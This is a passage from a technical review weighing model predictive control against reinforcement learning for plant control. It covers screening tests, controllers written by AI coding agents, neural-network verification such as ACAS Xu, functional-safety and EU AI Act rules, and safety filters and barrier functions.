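| Problem | What the model gets wrong | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | MPC | PPO | SAC | RL wins |
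|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, velocity noise | Random changes in the cart's speed | 0.11 | – | 101.4 | 131.6 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart, state noise | Random changes in all four states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 251.3 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart, track force | Friction and an uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Stirred-tank reactor | Reaction constants off by 5 and 10% | 0.003 | – | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 | 1,399.9 | 0 of 5 |
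| Drone near the floor | Extra lift close to the ground | 0.04 | – | 4.07 | 4.59 | diverged | 0 of 5 |

The test was right all five times. For the four problems it screened out, the test took 3 to 10 minutes, while tuning and training the better RL algorithm took 21 minutes to just over 3 hours.

A wrong model often does little harm because feedback corrects its errors, as the reactor and the drone show. The reactor changes slowly compared with the one-minute interval between decisions, so the MPC can correct each small error before it grows. The drone flew between 2 and 7 cm above the floor, where the air gave it extra lift of up to 8.6% of its weight, and feedback corrected for most of that lift.

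### Weaknesses of the screening test

Five simulated problems are a small sample, and learning was the right choice in only one, so a test that always recommended MPC would have been right on the other four. The drone result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the drone policies were trained on a specially shaped reward instead of the cost used to compare them with MPC.

The most serious gap is in the one case that RL won. The MPC's model omitted the track force, and Schulte and colleagues tuned the MPC on a simulated cart that also lacked it, whereas they tuned SAC on the cart that had the force.

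The missing force follows a short formula with four constants, two for the friction and two for the height and spacing of the bumps. An engineer who plotted the model's errors against the cart's position would probably see the bumps. Nobody tested an MPC with those terms added, or with a learned correction to its model, so SAC's 7.6% lower cost may only reflect a known error left uncorrected in MPC's model. An earlier experiment by Koryakovskiy and others, which Schulte and colleagues cite, suggests the same. On a similar cart, MPC did better than RL unless the model error was large enough and engineers couldn't remove the uncertainty by measuring the plant's parameters. A high $\rho$ is therefore a reason to improve the model first.

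$\kappa$ also doesn't predict how much RL will save. It was 0.98 in the track case, but SAC saved only 7.6%. One reason is that the simulated disturbances were much too large. They changed the pole's rate of rotation by up to about 1.8 radians per second in a single step, while the published formula for friction and bumps allows at most about 0.29. Overestimating $\kappa$ is a fairly safe mistake, because it only sends more problems on to the second part. But Schulte and colleagues set no cutoff for a low $\kappa$. They stopped at 0.11 in the velocity-noise case, although a saving of 11% would have been larger than SAC's saving in its only win.

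The second part can also miss patterns. If visitors warm the room every morning at nine, the model's error depends on the time of day, not the previous temperature or heater setting. Adding the time to the state wouldn't help if every recording began at the same hour, because the shuffled recordings would show the same pattern.

The test also becomes slow as systems grow. On a chain of masses and springs, finding the range of disturbances took 73 minutes with eight measured outputs and more than two hours with ten. Calculating $\kappa$ and $\rho$ took only about two minutes, so a faster way of finding the range would remove most of the delay. For now, the test is too slow for a humanoid robot or a power grid. It also addresses only model error, since both of its MPCs have the right objective and enough computing time.

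### Too little time to optimize

A learned policy has an advantage when the optimizer can't finish before a decision is due and using a shorter plan or a simpler model would make the decisions much worse. Engineers can check both conditions in advance by timing the solver on the computer that will run it and testing the simplified version.

Designers can replace a slow optimizer with a readable control law instead of a neural network. Such a law calculates each action from a written rule without searching over plans. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared readable laws with neural policies on four simulated plants and found the laws 2 to 40 times faster. Time limits can be a real obstacle for optimizers. In the same study, all 14 attempts at a form of MPC that simulates many possible plans at every step ran out of time. A tight deadline is therefore a good reason to do the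 hard computing beforehand, but a much weaker reason to accept an opaque controller.

### An objective the optimizer cannot express

RL can train on any score that a simulator can calculate, including one known only at the end of a run. Learning can outperform an optimizer that has to use a smoother substitute for that score if the substitute leads to worse behaviour, as it did for the MPC in drone racing.

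Another option is to keep a readable controller and tune its settings on the real score. Bayesian optimization, one of the methods that Schoellig and colleagues review, does this in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far, then picks the next settings where the predicted score is promising or very uncertain. This works for a PID loop with three gains or an MPC with a dozen weights, but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The case for RL is therefore strongest when the score is awkward and no controller with few settings does well on it.

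RL needs a reward, so it doesn't help when nobody can write down the objective at all. A policy can instead imitate skilled people, but it may also copy their mistakes.

### The labour of modelling

In the Indiana house, setting up RL took an estimated two engineer-days, compared with five for MPC. Savings like this matter when a company has to control thousands of cheap, slightly different plants. In a safety-critical role, avoiding an accident is well worth three extra days of an engineer's time, so saving labour was never a strong reason to accept an opaque policy, and it is weaker now that AI systems can do part of the modelling.

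*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) distinguishes between AI that writes a controller and AI that acts as one. A language model that chose the heater setting every 15 minutes would be at least as opaque as a neural policy and might be less consistent. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compared MPC, RL and language models at following a temperature profile. MPC had the smallest average error, and the language models' results varied widely. An AI that writes a controller finishes its work before the plant starts and leaves a program that engineers can read and test.

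Few studies have directly measured how much labour AI saves. In *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), AI assistance reduced the expert effort needed to write building-control modules by 40 to 60%. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* describes a system in which six AI agents share the work of building an MPC, from interpreting the data to correcting the code. The system produced a working controller in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for a single agent. If AI halved the five days that MPC took in the Indiana house, RL's advantage there would shrink from three days to half a day. But AI can also write reward functions and training code, so RL may need less labour too.

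*An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the design work for a simulated gas heater. GPT-5.4 received a model of the heater and decided which input should control the pressure and which the temperature. It then wrote two proportional-integral (PI) loops, added corrections for measured disturbances, and wrote the program that tuned them. When a file failed an automatic check, GPT-5.4 received the error message and tried again. Tuning reduced the error score by 26.5% relative to GPT-5.4's initial settings. There was no engineer's design for comparison, so we can't tell whether the final controller was good.

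Language models are better at choosing a controller's structure than at setting its parameters. In *AI Control Scientist*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to design controllers for 300 simulated systems of six types. The share of systems for which the agents met every requirement ranged from 74% in the hardest group to 100% in the easiest two. On the harder systems, success fell sharply when the language model had to set the parameters itself instead of passing them to a numerical optimizer. For tasks with continuous actions, *Code to Control* (2026) also uses a language model to write the program and a numerical search to fit its parameters.

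### AI-written controllers against learned policies

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether AI coding agents can replace an opaque policy with readable code. Three Claude models had an hour per attempt to write a controller as a single readable file without a neural network. The plants included three simulated walking or hopping figures with trained RL policies. To match RL, a controller had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of the policy's score. One of nine attempts succeeded on the hopper, and three of nine succeeded on each of the other two, a two-legged walker and a humanoid.

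The controllers that matched RL were often fragile. All three successful humanoids fell when their motors were 20% weaker. When the task also required robustness, two of nine attempts produced a humanoid that coped with weaker motors, a heavier torso, a slippery floor, stronger gravity and a 75-newton push. Both used a walking method published in 2007, which steps through a fixed cycle of poses and places each foot according to the body's position and speed. An RL policy trained with varied physics and pushes failed the same test.

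The result reversed under stronger pushes. At 100 newtons, an RL policy trained with even more variation completed 95% of its runs, while the best AI-written controller completed 67.5%. That is a substantial advantage for learning in a robot that might fall on someone. The advantage may not be permanent, since each AI agent had only an hour to write its controller and started from scratch. The RL results were also limited, because each policy came from a single training run.

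Two other studies found similar strengths on different tasks. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write control laws for 13 simulated fluid-flow problems. With the same number of simulations, the agents matched or beat the best deep RL policy on 10. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let an agent read the simulator's source code before writing its policy. The agent's policies beat a standard RL method on 15 of 16 tasks, often with far fewer simulated steps. In one navigation task, the agent reached the target after 1,789 steps, while the best RL method took 400,000.

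Most of the tasks in that second study were games, and a real reactor, unlike a game, has no source code to read. The agent also did worse when it had to build controllers from recorded data. On simulated locomotion it scored 59.9, against 80.6 for the best RL method. On tasks with a robotic hand it scored 17.4, against 34.8 for a network that copied demonstrations. For one locomotion task, the agent fitted a statistical formula to 10,000 recorded steps. That formula is hardly easier to read than a neural policy, so asking an AI for code does not guarantee a transparent controller.

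### Errors in AI-written optimizers

AI-written optimizers are often excellent when they respect every limit, but they sometimes fail to. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 31 planning tasks from commercial projects worth $3.68 million in total. The best model met every hard constraint in 88% of its attempts, and the plans that passed were on average within about 2% of the experts' quality. The other 12% broke at least one rule or were otherwise unusable. The tasks involved business decisions rather than control loops, but a missing limit in a reactor's optimizer could injure someone.

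Running the program doesn't reveal every mistake. *NLData2Opt* (2026) found that many AI-written optimization models ran without errors but gave wrong answers because they misstated the problem. Luna Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks can't guarantee that the code does what the engineer meant.

A few successful trials aren't enough either. In 42 of the 115 failed attempts in the study by Wei and colleagues, the agent had done well in its last practice test, which used only five starting conditions. After five successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

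AI-written code therefore shifts some of the work from building a controller to checking it. This is still better than having an opaque policy, because an engineer can look for a missing temperature limit in a program. AI-written code also makes Rudin's milder proposal easier to follow. An organization that wants to use a black box could first ask coding agents for a readable controller and publish the results, including the number of attempts, since one failure proves little. If each attempt had a one-in-nine chance of success, as on the hopper, the organization would need about 20 attempts to have a 90% chance of finding a controller that works.

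## What it costs to audit and certify a learned controller

If an organization cannot find a readable controller, it still has to show that its black box is safe. The third premise of the case for optimizers is that opacity makes this assurance costly. Assurance involves five jobs: stating what the controller must do, verifying before use that it does so, monitoring it in use, explaining incidents, and approving it again after a change. A neural network makes some of these jobs much harder and others barely harder, and an optimizer has its own difficulties.

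### The five audit jobs

The heater in a ward for premature babies must keep the air between 22 and 26 °C. It could be controlled by model predictive control (MPC) with both limits written in, or by a neural policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) with a penalty for leaving that range.

Stating the requirements takes about the same work for the MPC and the learned policy. Someone has to decide whether the ward may spend five minutes at 21.9 °C and what the heater should do when the thermometer fails. The MPC's designers have to settle part of this before they build it, while the policy's designers can start training with a rough penalty and leave the details open. An auditor needs the same answers for both, and written limits may omit a case that nobody thought of. If the thermometer sticks at 21 °C, an optimizer will keep heating an overheated ward even if its temperature limits are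 correct.

The two controllers differ most in how they are verified before use. For the MPC, an inspector can read the limits, test the heat model against a thermometer and check the argument that the planning problem will stay solvable. Because the solver can fail or run late, the inspector also has to examine the fallback controller and the worst-case computing time. If someone leaves a door open and the ward falls to 20 °C, for example, no plan can reach 22 °C within one step, so the solver returns an error instead of a heater setting. Designers usually avoid this by replacing the limit with a steep penalty for breaking it, as Krinner and colleagues did for their drone, but then the limit is no longer guaranteed.

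Unlike the MPC, a network performs the same arithmetic at every step, so it always produces a setting and its computing time is easy to predict. But nothing in its weights corresponds to 22 °C, so auditors have to establish by testing or proof what they could have read in the MPC.

Listing everything a controller might do is hard even when the controller is an optimizer. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues showed in 2002 that when the plant and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, MPC divides the possible measurements into regions and applies a linear formula in each. Many neural networks have the same structure, and in both cases the number of regions can grow exponentially. MPC's advantage is that nobody needs to list the regions, because any plan the solver accepts meets the written limits, provided that the model is right.

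The MPC is easier to monitor because it produces a forecast at every step. An alarm can go off when the next measurement differs too much from the forecast, or when the solver fails. The policy outputs only a heater setting. Its operators could run a separate heat model alongside it to get a forecast, but they would then have to build the model that RL was supposed to make unnecessary.

After an incident, engineers can replay either controller if they logged the measurements and kept the software version. The MPC's replay shows which limit was binding and which forecast was wrong. With the network, they can alter one reading at a time to see which one changed the action, but that doesn't show what a repair would change elsewhere. The MPC loses this advantage when the cause lies outside the controller. In the four Belgian test houses, the MPC acted on scrambled meter data, and an input log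 would have exposed that fault just as well for a network.

Ease of editing should help most when a changed controller needs re-approval. If someone raises the ward's lower limit to 23 °C, the MPC's auditors mainly have to check that the heater is strong enough to keep the problem solvable. Retraining the policy may change every weight, so earlier test results no longer apply directly. If the tests and proofs run automatically, repeating them mainly takes computer time. A small edit to an optimizer can also need a long review, as Boeing's change to MCAS should have had.

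### Why testing alone takes decades

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a controller fails less than once per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years for one unit. If it fails once during the test, the total rises to about 474,000 hours. The limit of one failure every 16 months for the distillation column in Yokkaichi came from the same arithmetic, applied to four years without a failure.

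The rule applies equally to optimizers and networks, so an MPC that nobody had analysed would need the same 34 years of testing. An optimizer needs less testing only if other evidence, such as an inspection of its model and limits, can replace some of those hours, and there is no accepted formula for how many hours such evidence replaces.

A thousand identical heaters would collect 300,000 hours in twelve and a half days. If those days fell in June, however, the test would include no freezing nights, and it would be more like a thorough test of one fortnight than 34 years of service. Identical software can also fail in every unit at once, and an average failure rate per unit doesn't reveal that risk. Few operators have a large fleet. Waymo does, but Boston Dynamics' robots, which together run about 2,000 hours a week, would need almost three years, and the column in Yokkaichi has no duplicates.

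Real tests also expose people to a controller whose safety is still in question. Engineers can avoid this by letting the old controller run the heater while the policy only computes what it would have done. This reveals strange choices, but the measurements still reflect the old controller's actions, so the test can't show one of the policy's mistakes leading to another.

Simulation is safe and fast. A hundred computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, finish 300,000 hours in three. But the real failure rate is the sum of two parts:

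$$\lambda_{\text{real}}=\lambda_{\text{modelled}}+\lambda_{\text{missing}}$$

Simulated testing can put an upper limit only on the rate of failures that the simulator can produce. If a sticking relay would make the policy fail once in 50,000 hours, but the simulator doesn't model sticking relays, a billion simulated hours won't reveal the problem.

Simulation is more useful for concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose storms occupy one hour in a thousand, and engineers have good reason to believe that the policy can fail only in a storm. Then 300 storm hours without a failure support the same bound on the failure rate as 300,000 failure-free hours of ordinary operation. The weak point is the assumption that the policy can fail only in storms, which is easier to defend for a controller whose reasoning people can follow.

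An independent cutout reduces the required testing further. If it prevents harm in 99 out of 100 controller failures, the controller can fail once per 1,000 hours and the ward will still meet the original target. Demonstrating that failure rate takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. This calculation doesn't hold if the cutout and the controller share a thermometer, because one fault can then disable both.

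### What verifiers proved about ACAS Xu

A proof can cover situations that no test reaches. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong left or right turn, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated the best advice by optimization over a written model of encounters and stored the answers in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took up more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice for all the situations between the simulated ones.

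A tiny policy for the heated room shows how a proof works. Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. With two such units, the heater power at temperature $T$ could be

$$u=\max(0,\,20.5-T)-\max(0,\,19.5-T)$$

Suppose the heater must run at half power or more at every temperature from 10 to 20 °C. The verifier first bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0.5 and 10.5 and the second between 0 and 9.5, so $u$ lies between −9 and 10.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, so the verifier splits the range at 19.5 °C, where the second unit switches off. Below that point, $T$ cancels and $u$ is exactly 1. Above it, $u$ is $20.5-T$, which is at least 0.5. Together, the two cases prove the requirement for every temperature in the range, including those nobody tested.

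Each unit can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, can have up to about $10^{90}$ cases. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The table gives some of Reluplex's results.

| Requirement | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
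| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Unfinished | – |
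| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | Disproved for the one network tested | 11 hours |

Checking all ten requirements took about ten days of computing, not counting the unfinished cases. The disproof in the last row was useful because it included a specific situation in which the network disagreed with the original table.

Another result exposed a mistake in the requirements. Networks were never supposed to rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the intruder was distant and slow, but 35 networks broke this rule. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Finding a single violation doesn't show how common the behaviour is. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes a method for counting violations and reports that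 one network broke the rule for at least 2.35% of the inputs the rule covers.

Verifiers are now far faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with 139 proofs and 47 disproofs. Each question had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set took at most six hours on one rented machine. Two developers built one of the three programs, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it came second in the main competition. AI can therefore make auditing tools, as well as controllers, less work to build.

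These programs also make mistakes. In the main competition, the fourth-placed verifier gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to supply proofs that other software can confirm. The battery's linear program already came with such a proof, a few lines long.

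A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams, and a year later eleven teams faced networks with up to 138 million parameters. For one group of image classifiers, with up to 7.4 million parameters, the teams had to determine whether moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre could change the classification. Nine programs settled every question about an aircraft-taxiing controller with 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Proofs that covered a controller's entire operating range involved much smaller networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. The default policy network for the stirred-tank reactor is only slightly larger than these.

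Engineers can also check a network against every entry of the table it replaces. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. The networks were right for 99.65% of the entries in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, the two systems took up about 5 MB and 223 MB, small enough for a current flight computer with 512 MB.

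This guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. It also depends on having the table. Stating the requirements took almost no work because an optimizer had already computed the right answer for every entry. A policy trained from scratch with RL has no such precomputed answers to check against.

### Proofs about the controller and the plant together

The ten ACAS Xu requirements concern the advice at a single moment, so proving them doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. To prove that a collision can't happen, a verifier has to combine the network with the equations of flight and follow every possible path. It starts with a range of initial states, computes a range that contains all the possible next states but is slightly too large, and repeats. The excess accumulates, and the range may eventually overlap a forbidden region that no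 real path enters, making the result inconclusive.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a new verifier, CLIPPER, on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The requirement did not hold in four of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. A cruise-control problem took half a second. A wheeled vehicle took 79 seconds with CLIPPER, 13 with a rival program and about four and a half hours with an older one. None of the programs could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables, or a spacecraft docking problem with only four.

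These proofs hold only up to the last time step they cover. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a way to remove this limit. Engineers first prove, without considering the network, which actions keep the controlled system safe indefinitely. They then check that the network chooses only those actions. The paper's main test used networks for vertical collision avoidance.

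Both approaches need equations for the plant, and as with MPC, their guarantees are only as reliable as those equations. This complicates the case for learning, because a learned policy is most attractive where nobody can write a usable model, which is also where a proof is hardest to obtain.

### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and the process-industry standard IEC 61511 is based on it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and the 3/n rule gives the failure-free test time needed to show that the function meets it.

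| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Clean hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

No manufacturer can test for that long, so the standard applies the figures mainly to random hardware faults. For software, it instead prescribes development methods, such as traceable requirements, reviews and tests that exercise every part of the code. Some of these methods reveal little about a neural network. A single input can run every line of the code that evaluates the network, so full code coverage is no evidence that the weights are right.

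The 2010 edition mentions AI in its software tables only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that use from level 2 upwards, but it does not ban neural controllers. A more important rule for them is that the owner of a control system outside the safety functions may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, whether the controller is a PID loop, an optimizer or a network. A plant that needs a lower rate must get it from separate protection. If that protection is adequate, a learned controller can avoid most of the certification burden, because nobody is relying on it for safety.

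In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects how often that function has to act. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, which the two bodies have been drafting TS 22440 to provide.

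### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators by adding "learning assurance" to the usual development process in its guidance. According to Christensen and colleagues, applicants must establish limits on how far performance may fall on new data, verify the system against formal requirements, and show that it behaves stably across all intended operating conditions, including rare ones. They conclude that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives. Researchers have fitted some learned systems into conventional aviation standards up to assurance level C, the middle of five levels. Above that level, the usual methods are insufficient.

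The second issue of EASA's guidance, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA has since proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no person present. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the third issue as proposed. A company that starts work on a learned flight controller now can't be sure which evidence it will eventually need, and this uncertainty adds to the cost of certification.

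### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act lists AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A neural network that decides when to disconnect an overloaded power line would very likely qualify. It is less clear whether a learned policy that dispatches generators would. The Act's definition of a safety component covers components whose failure endangers people or property, but its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as unnecessary for the system to function, and a grid can't function without dispatch. Chemical reactors aren't on the list, although AI in their equipment may be high-risk under product-safety law.

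Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. For critical infrastructure, they generally assess their own compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so planning updates in advance can avoid a new assessment.

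These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An optimizer may face the same duties, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) don't clearly exclude conventional optimization from the AI Act. They include "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI. But they also exclude systems that accelerate or approximate well-established optimization methods, and treat many years of use as a sign that a system only does basic data processing. MPC, which refineries have used since the 1970s, fits both passages. A PID loop is easier to classify because it follows rules that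 people wrote, and the Act excludes such systems.

The exclusion extends to machine-learning models that approximate parts of an optimization problem while maintaining performance. The owner of a neural network that imitates a slow MPC could therefore argue that the network is exempt, even though the readable MPC might be covered. The guidelines aren't binding and rule out automatic answers, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately have to decide. A company that chooses MPC for a safety role in a power grid therefore can't count on avoiding the Act. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, criticized the first version of the guidelines on several points, including the paragraph on optimization.

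### Estimates of the cost

A direct test of the third premise would compare the cost of assuring an optimizer with the cost of assuring a network for the same role. The verification studies don't make this comparison. Katz et al. and Akinwande et al. measured computing time, which is cheap, but not the time engineers spend writing requirements, building models and answering a regulator's questions.

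When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These forecasts averaged over uses as different as screening job applicants and running waterworks. They left out the cost of meeting functional-safety standards, which is likely to be much larger for a reactor or an aircraft.

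The operators' six-month review in Yokkaichi gives a rough idea of the labour involved. An MPC would also have needed a trial period, so only part of that time is due to the learned controller's opacity. The cost per unit falls as more units share the same controller, so a manufacturer of 100,000 identical incubator heaters can afford a proof that would be far too expensive for the owner of a single column.

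## Combining learned components with optimizers and safety filters

If proving properties of a network is impractical, its owner can give the network less to decide. According to the fourth premise of the case for optimizers, operators who do this can still keep most of the benefit of learning. The table lists six designs, starting with the one that gives the learned component the least authority.

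| Design | Learned part | Readable part | Strongest guarantee, and what it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned forecast or model inside MPC | Predictions | Objective and limits | The plant stays within its limits with high probability, if engineers can bound the prediction error |
| Learned starting point for a solver | First guess at the plan | The whole written problem | Every plan the solver accepts meets the limits, if the model is right |
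| MPC tuned by RL | Weights, sometimes model parameters | The form of the problem and every number in it | Same as for ordinary MPC, if tuning leaves the model and limits accurate |
| Bounded learned correction | A small addition to each action | The conventional controller and the size of the bound | The plant stays close to its usual course, if the conventional controller tolerates disturbances of that size |
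| Policy behind a filter or backup | Every proposed action | The rule for overriding it, unless that is learned too | The plant never leaves a safe set, if the filter's model and sensors are good enough |
| Policy alone | Every action | Only the inputs and outputs | Whatever a verifier can prove about the network |

Authority here means how directly the learned part sets the plant's inputs. It is only a rough guide to danger. For example, if a learned forecast wrongly predicts that a reactor will cool by itself, an MPC will withhold needed cooling even if its limits are correct.

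### Learning inside the optimizer

Suppose engineers know only that the heated room loses between 1.5% and 2.5% of the temperature difference per step. To be sure of 20 °C at eight, the MPC has to plan for 2.5%. That takes 23 steps at full power, so the heater starts at 2:15 instead of 4:45. Once a few nights of data have narrowed the range to between 1.9% and 2.1%, the heater can start at 4:15. Learning reduces the extra heating time needed for safety, and the room is warm by eight every night, even before the range has narrowed.

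Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove a general version of this result. Their controller keeps every model that fits the data. It follows a plan only if, under all of those models, the plant would stay within its limits and end in a known safe set. To keep learning, it looks for safe plans that would reach informative states under at least one model. Following such a plan is useful even if that model's prediction is wrong, because the deviation is also informative.

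The plant stays within its limits throughout learning and, in finite time, comes close to its best achievable performance, with a probability that engineers choose in advance. The proof assumes that engineers know a limit on the noise, a set of states that is safe from the start, and a bound on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. That last bound is hard to justify for a real plant.

A learned starting point carries less risk. A solver improves a first guess step by step, and a network trained on solved problems can supply a good one. For the battery's linear program, the guess affects only the computing time, because a solver that runs to the end always reaches the optimum of 45 euros. In a nonlinear problem, the guess can also determine which of several plans the solver returns, such as passing a tree on the left or the right, but either plan must still meet the written limits.

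A planner can also take its starting guess from an old plan instead of a neural network. *Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) does this while training a planner that simulates many random plans. Training then needs only about 10% as many simulated plans per problem as the planner uses when it controls the plant. A learned guess should have to outperform this simpler method.

RL can also tune the numbers in the planning problem, as it did in the Indiana house. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) uses RL to set the weights in the objective and how quickly a simulated vehicle may approach each obstacle. Engineers write the equations of motion and the obstacles' boundaries, and RL does not change them. The simplest version has two tunable numbers for each obstacle at each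 future step, so a ten-step plan around three obstacles has 60. In another version, a neural network chooses the approach rates. This version works better with short plans, but its rates are harder to interpret and can change abruptly from one step to the next.

None of these versions guarantees that the vehicle avoids the obstacles. When the motors are too weak for any plan to meet every limit, the optimizer may break a limit for a penalty. Banker and colleagues add that tuning can make a planning problem unsolvable, and that solving and differentiating the problem at every training step is slow.

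A more modest option is to learn only an estimate of the costs after the plan ends, as in *Reinforced model predictive control (RL-MPC) for building energy management* (Arroyo, Manna and colleagues, 2022). The estimate changes how the optimizer ranks plans without changing which plans are allowed. The paper's hybrid controller met the constraints in a simulated building, but it has no proof of safety.

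### A bounded correction to a conventional controller

In a design called residual learning, a conventional controller computes an action and a neural network adds a correction. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2019) applied this design to a real robot assembling blocks. Conventional feedback control handled the part of the task it could solve, and reinforcement learning was used to learn the rest.

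If engineers cap the correction, they can calculate its worst possible effect. In the heated room, a controller that applies half of full power per degree of error settles at 18.75 °C. Suppose a network may add or subtract up to 10% of full power. Each step shrinks any deviation from 18.75 °C to 68% of its size, and the correction then adds at most 0.06 °C. The deviation can never exceed $0.06/(1-0.68)$, or 0.19 °C, even if the network always outputs the worst possible correction.

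The cap limits the benefit just as much. To remove the 1.25 °C shortfall, the network would need a correction of two thirds of full power, but a cap that high would also let it hold the room at 17.5 °C. Residual learning is therefore most useful when the conventional controller is already nearly right. For a nonlinear plant, the calculation requires a proof that the conventional controller tolerates disturbances as large as the cap, a property control theorists call input-to-state stability.

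### A barrier function for a braking cart

Lee's cart, which can brake at 2 metres per second squared, shows how a safety filter works. Let $d$ be the distance left before the cart reaches its required clearance from the wall, and $v$ its speed towards the wall. Stopping takes $v^2/4$ metres, so engineers can define

$$h(x)=d-\frac{v^2}{4}$$

and call a state safe if $h(x)\ge 0$. In Lee's example, with 0.15 metres left at 1 metre per second, $h$ is −0.10, so the state is already unsafe.

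To keep $h$ from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$h\big(x(k+1)\big)\ \ge\ (1-a)\,h\big(x(k)\big)$$

The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets what share of the remaining margin the cart may use in one step. A function $h$ for which some available action always meets this condition is a control barrier function. The filter then finds the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal:

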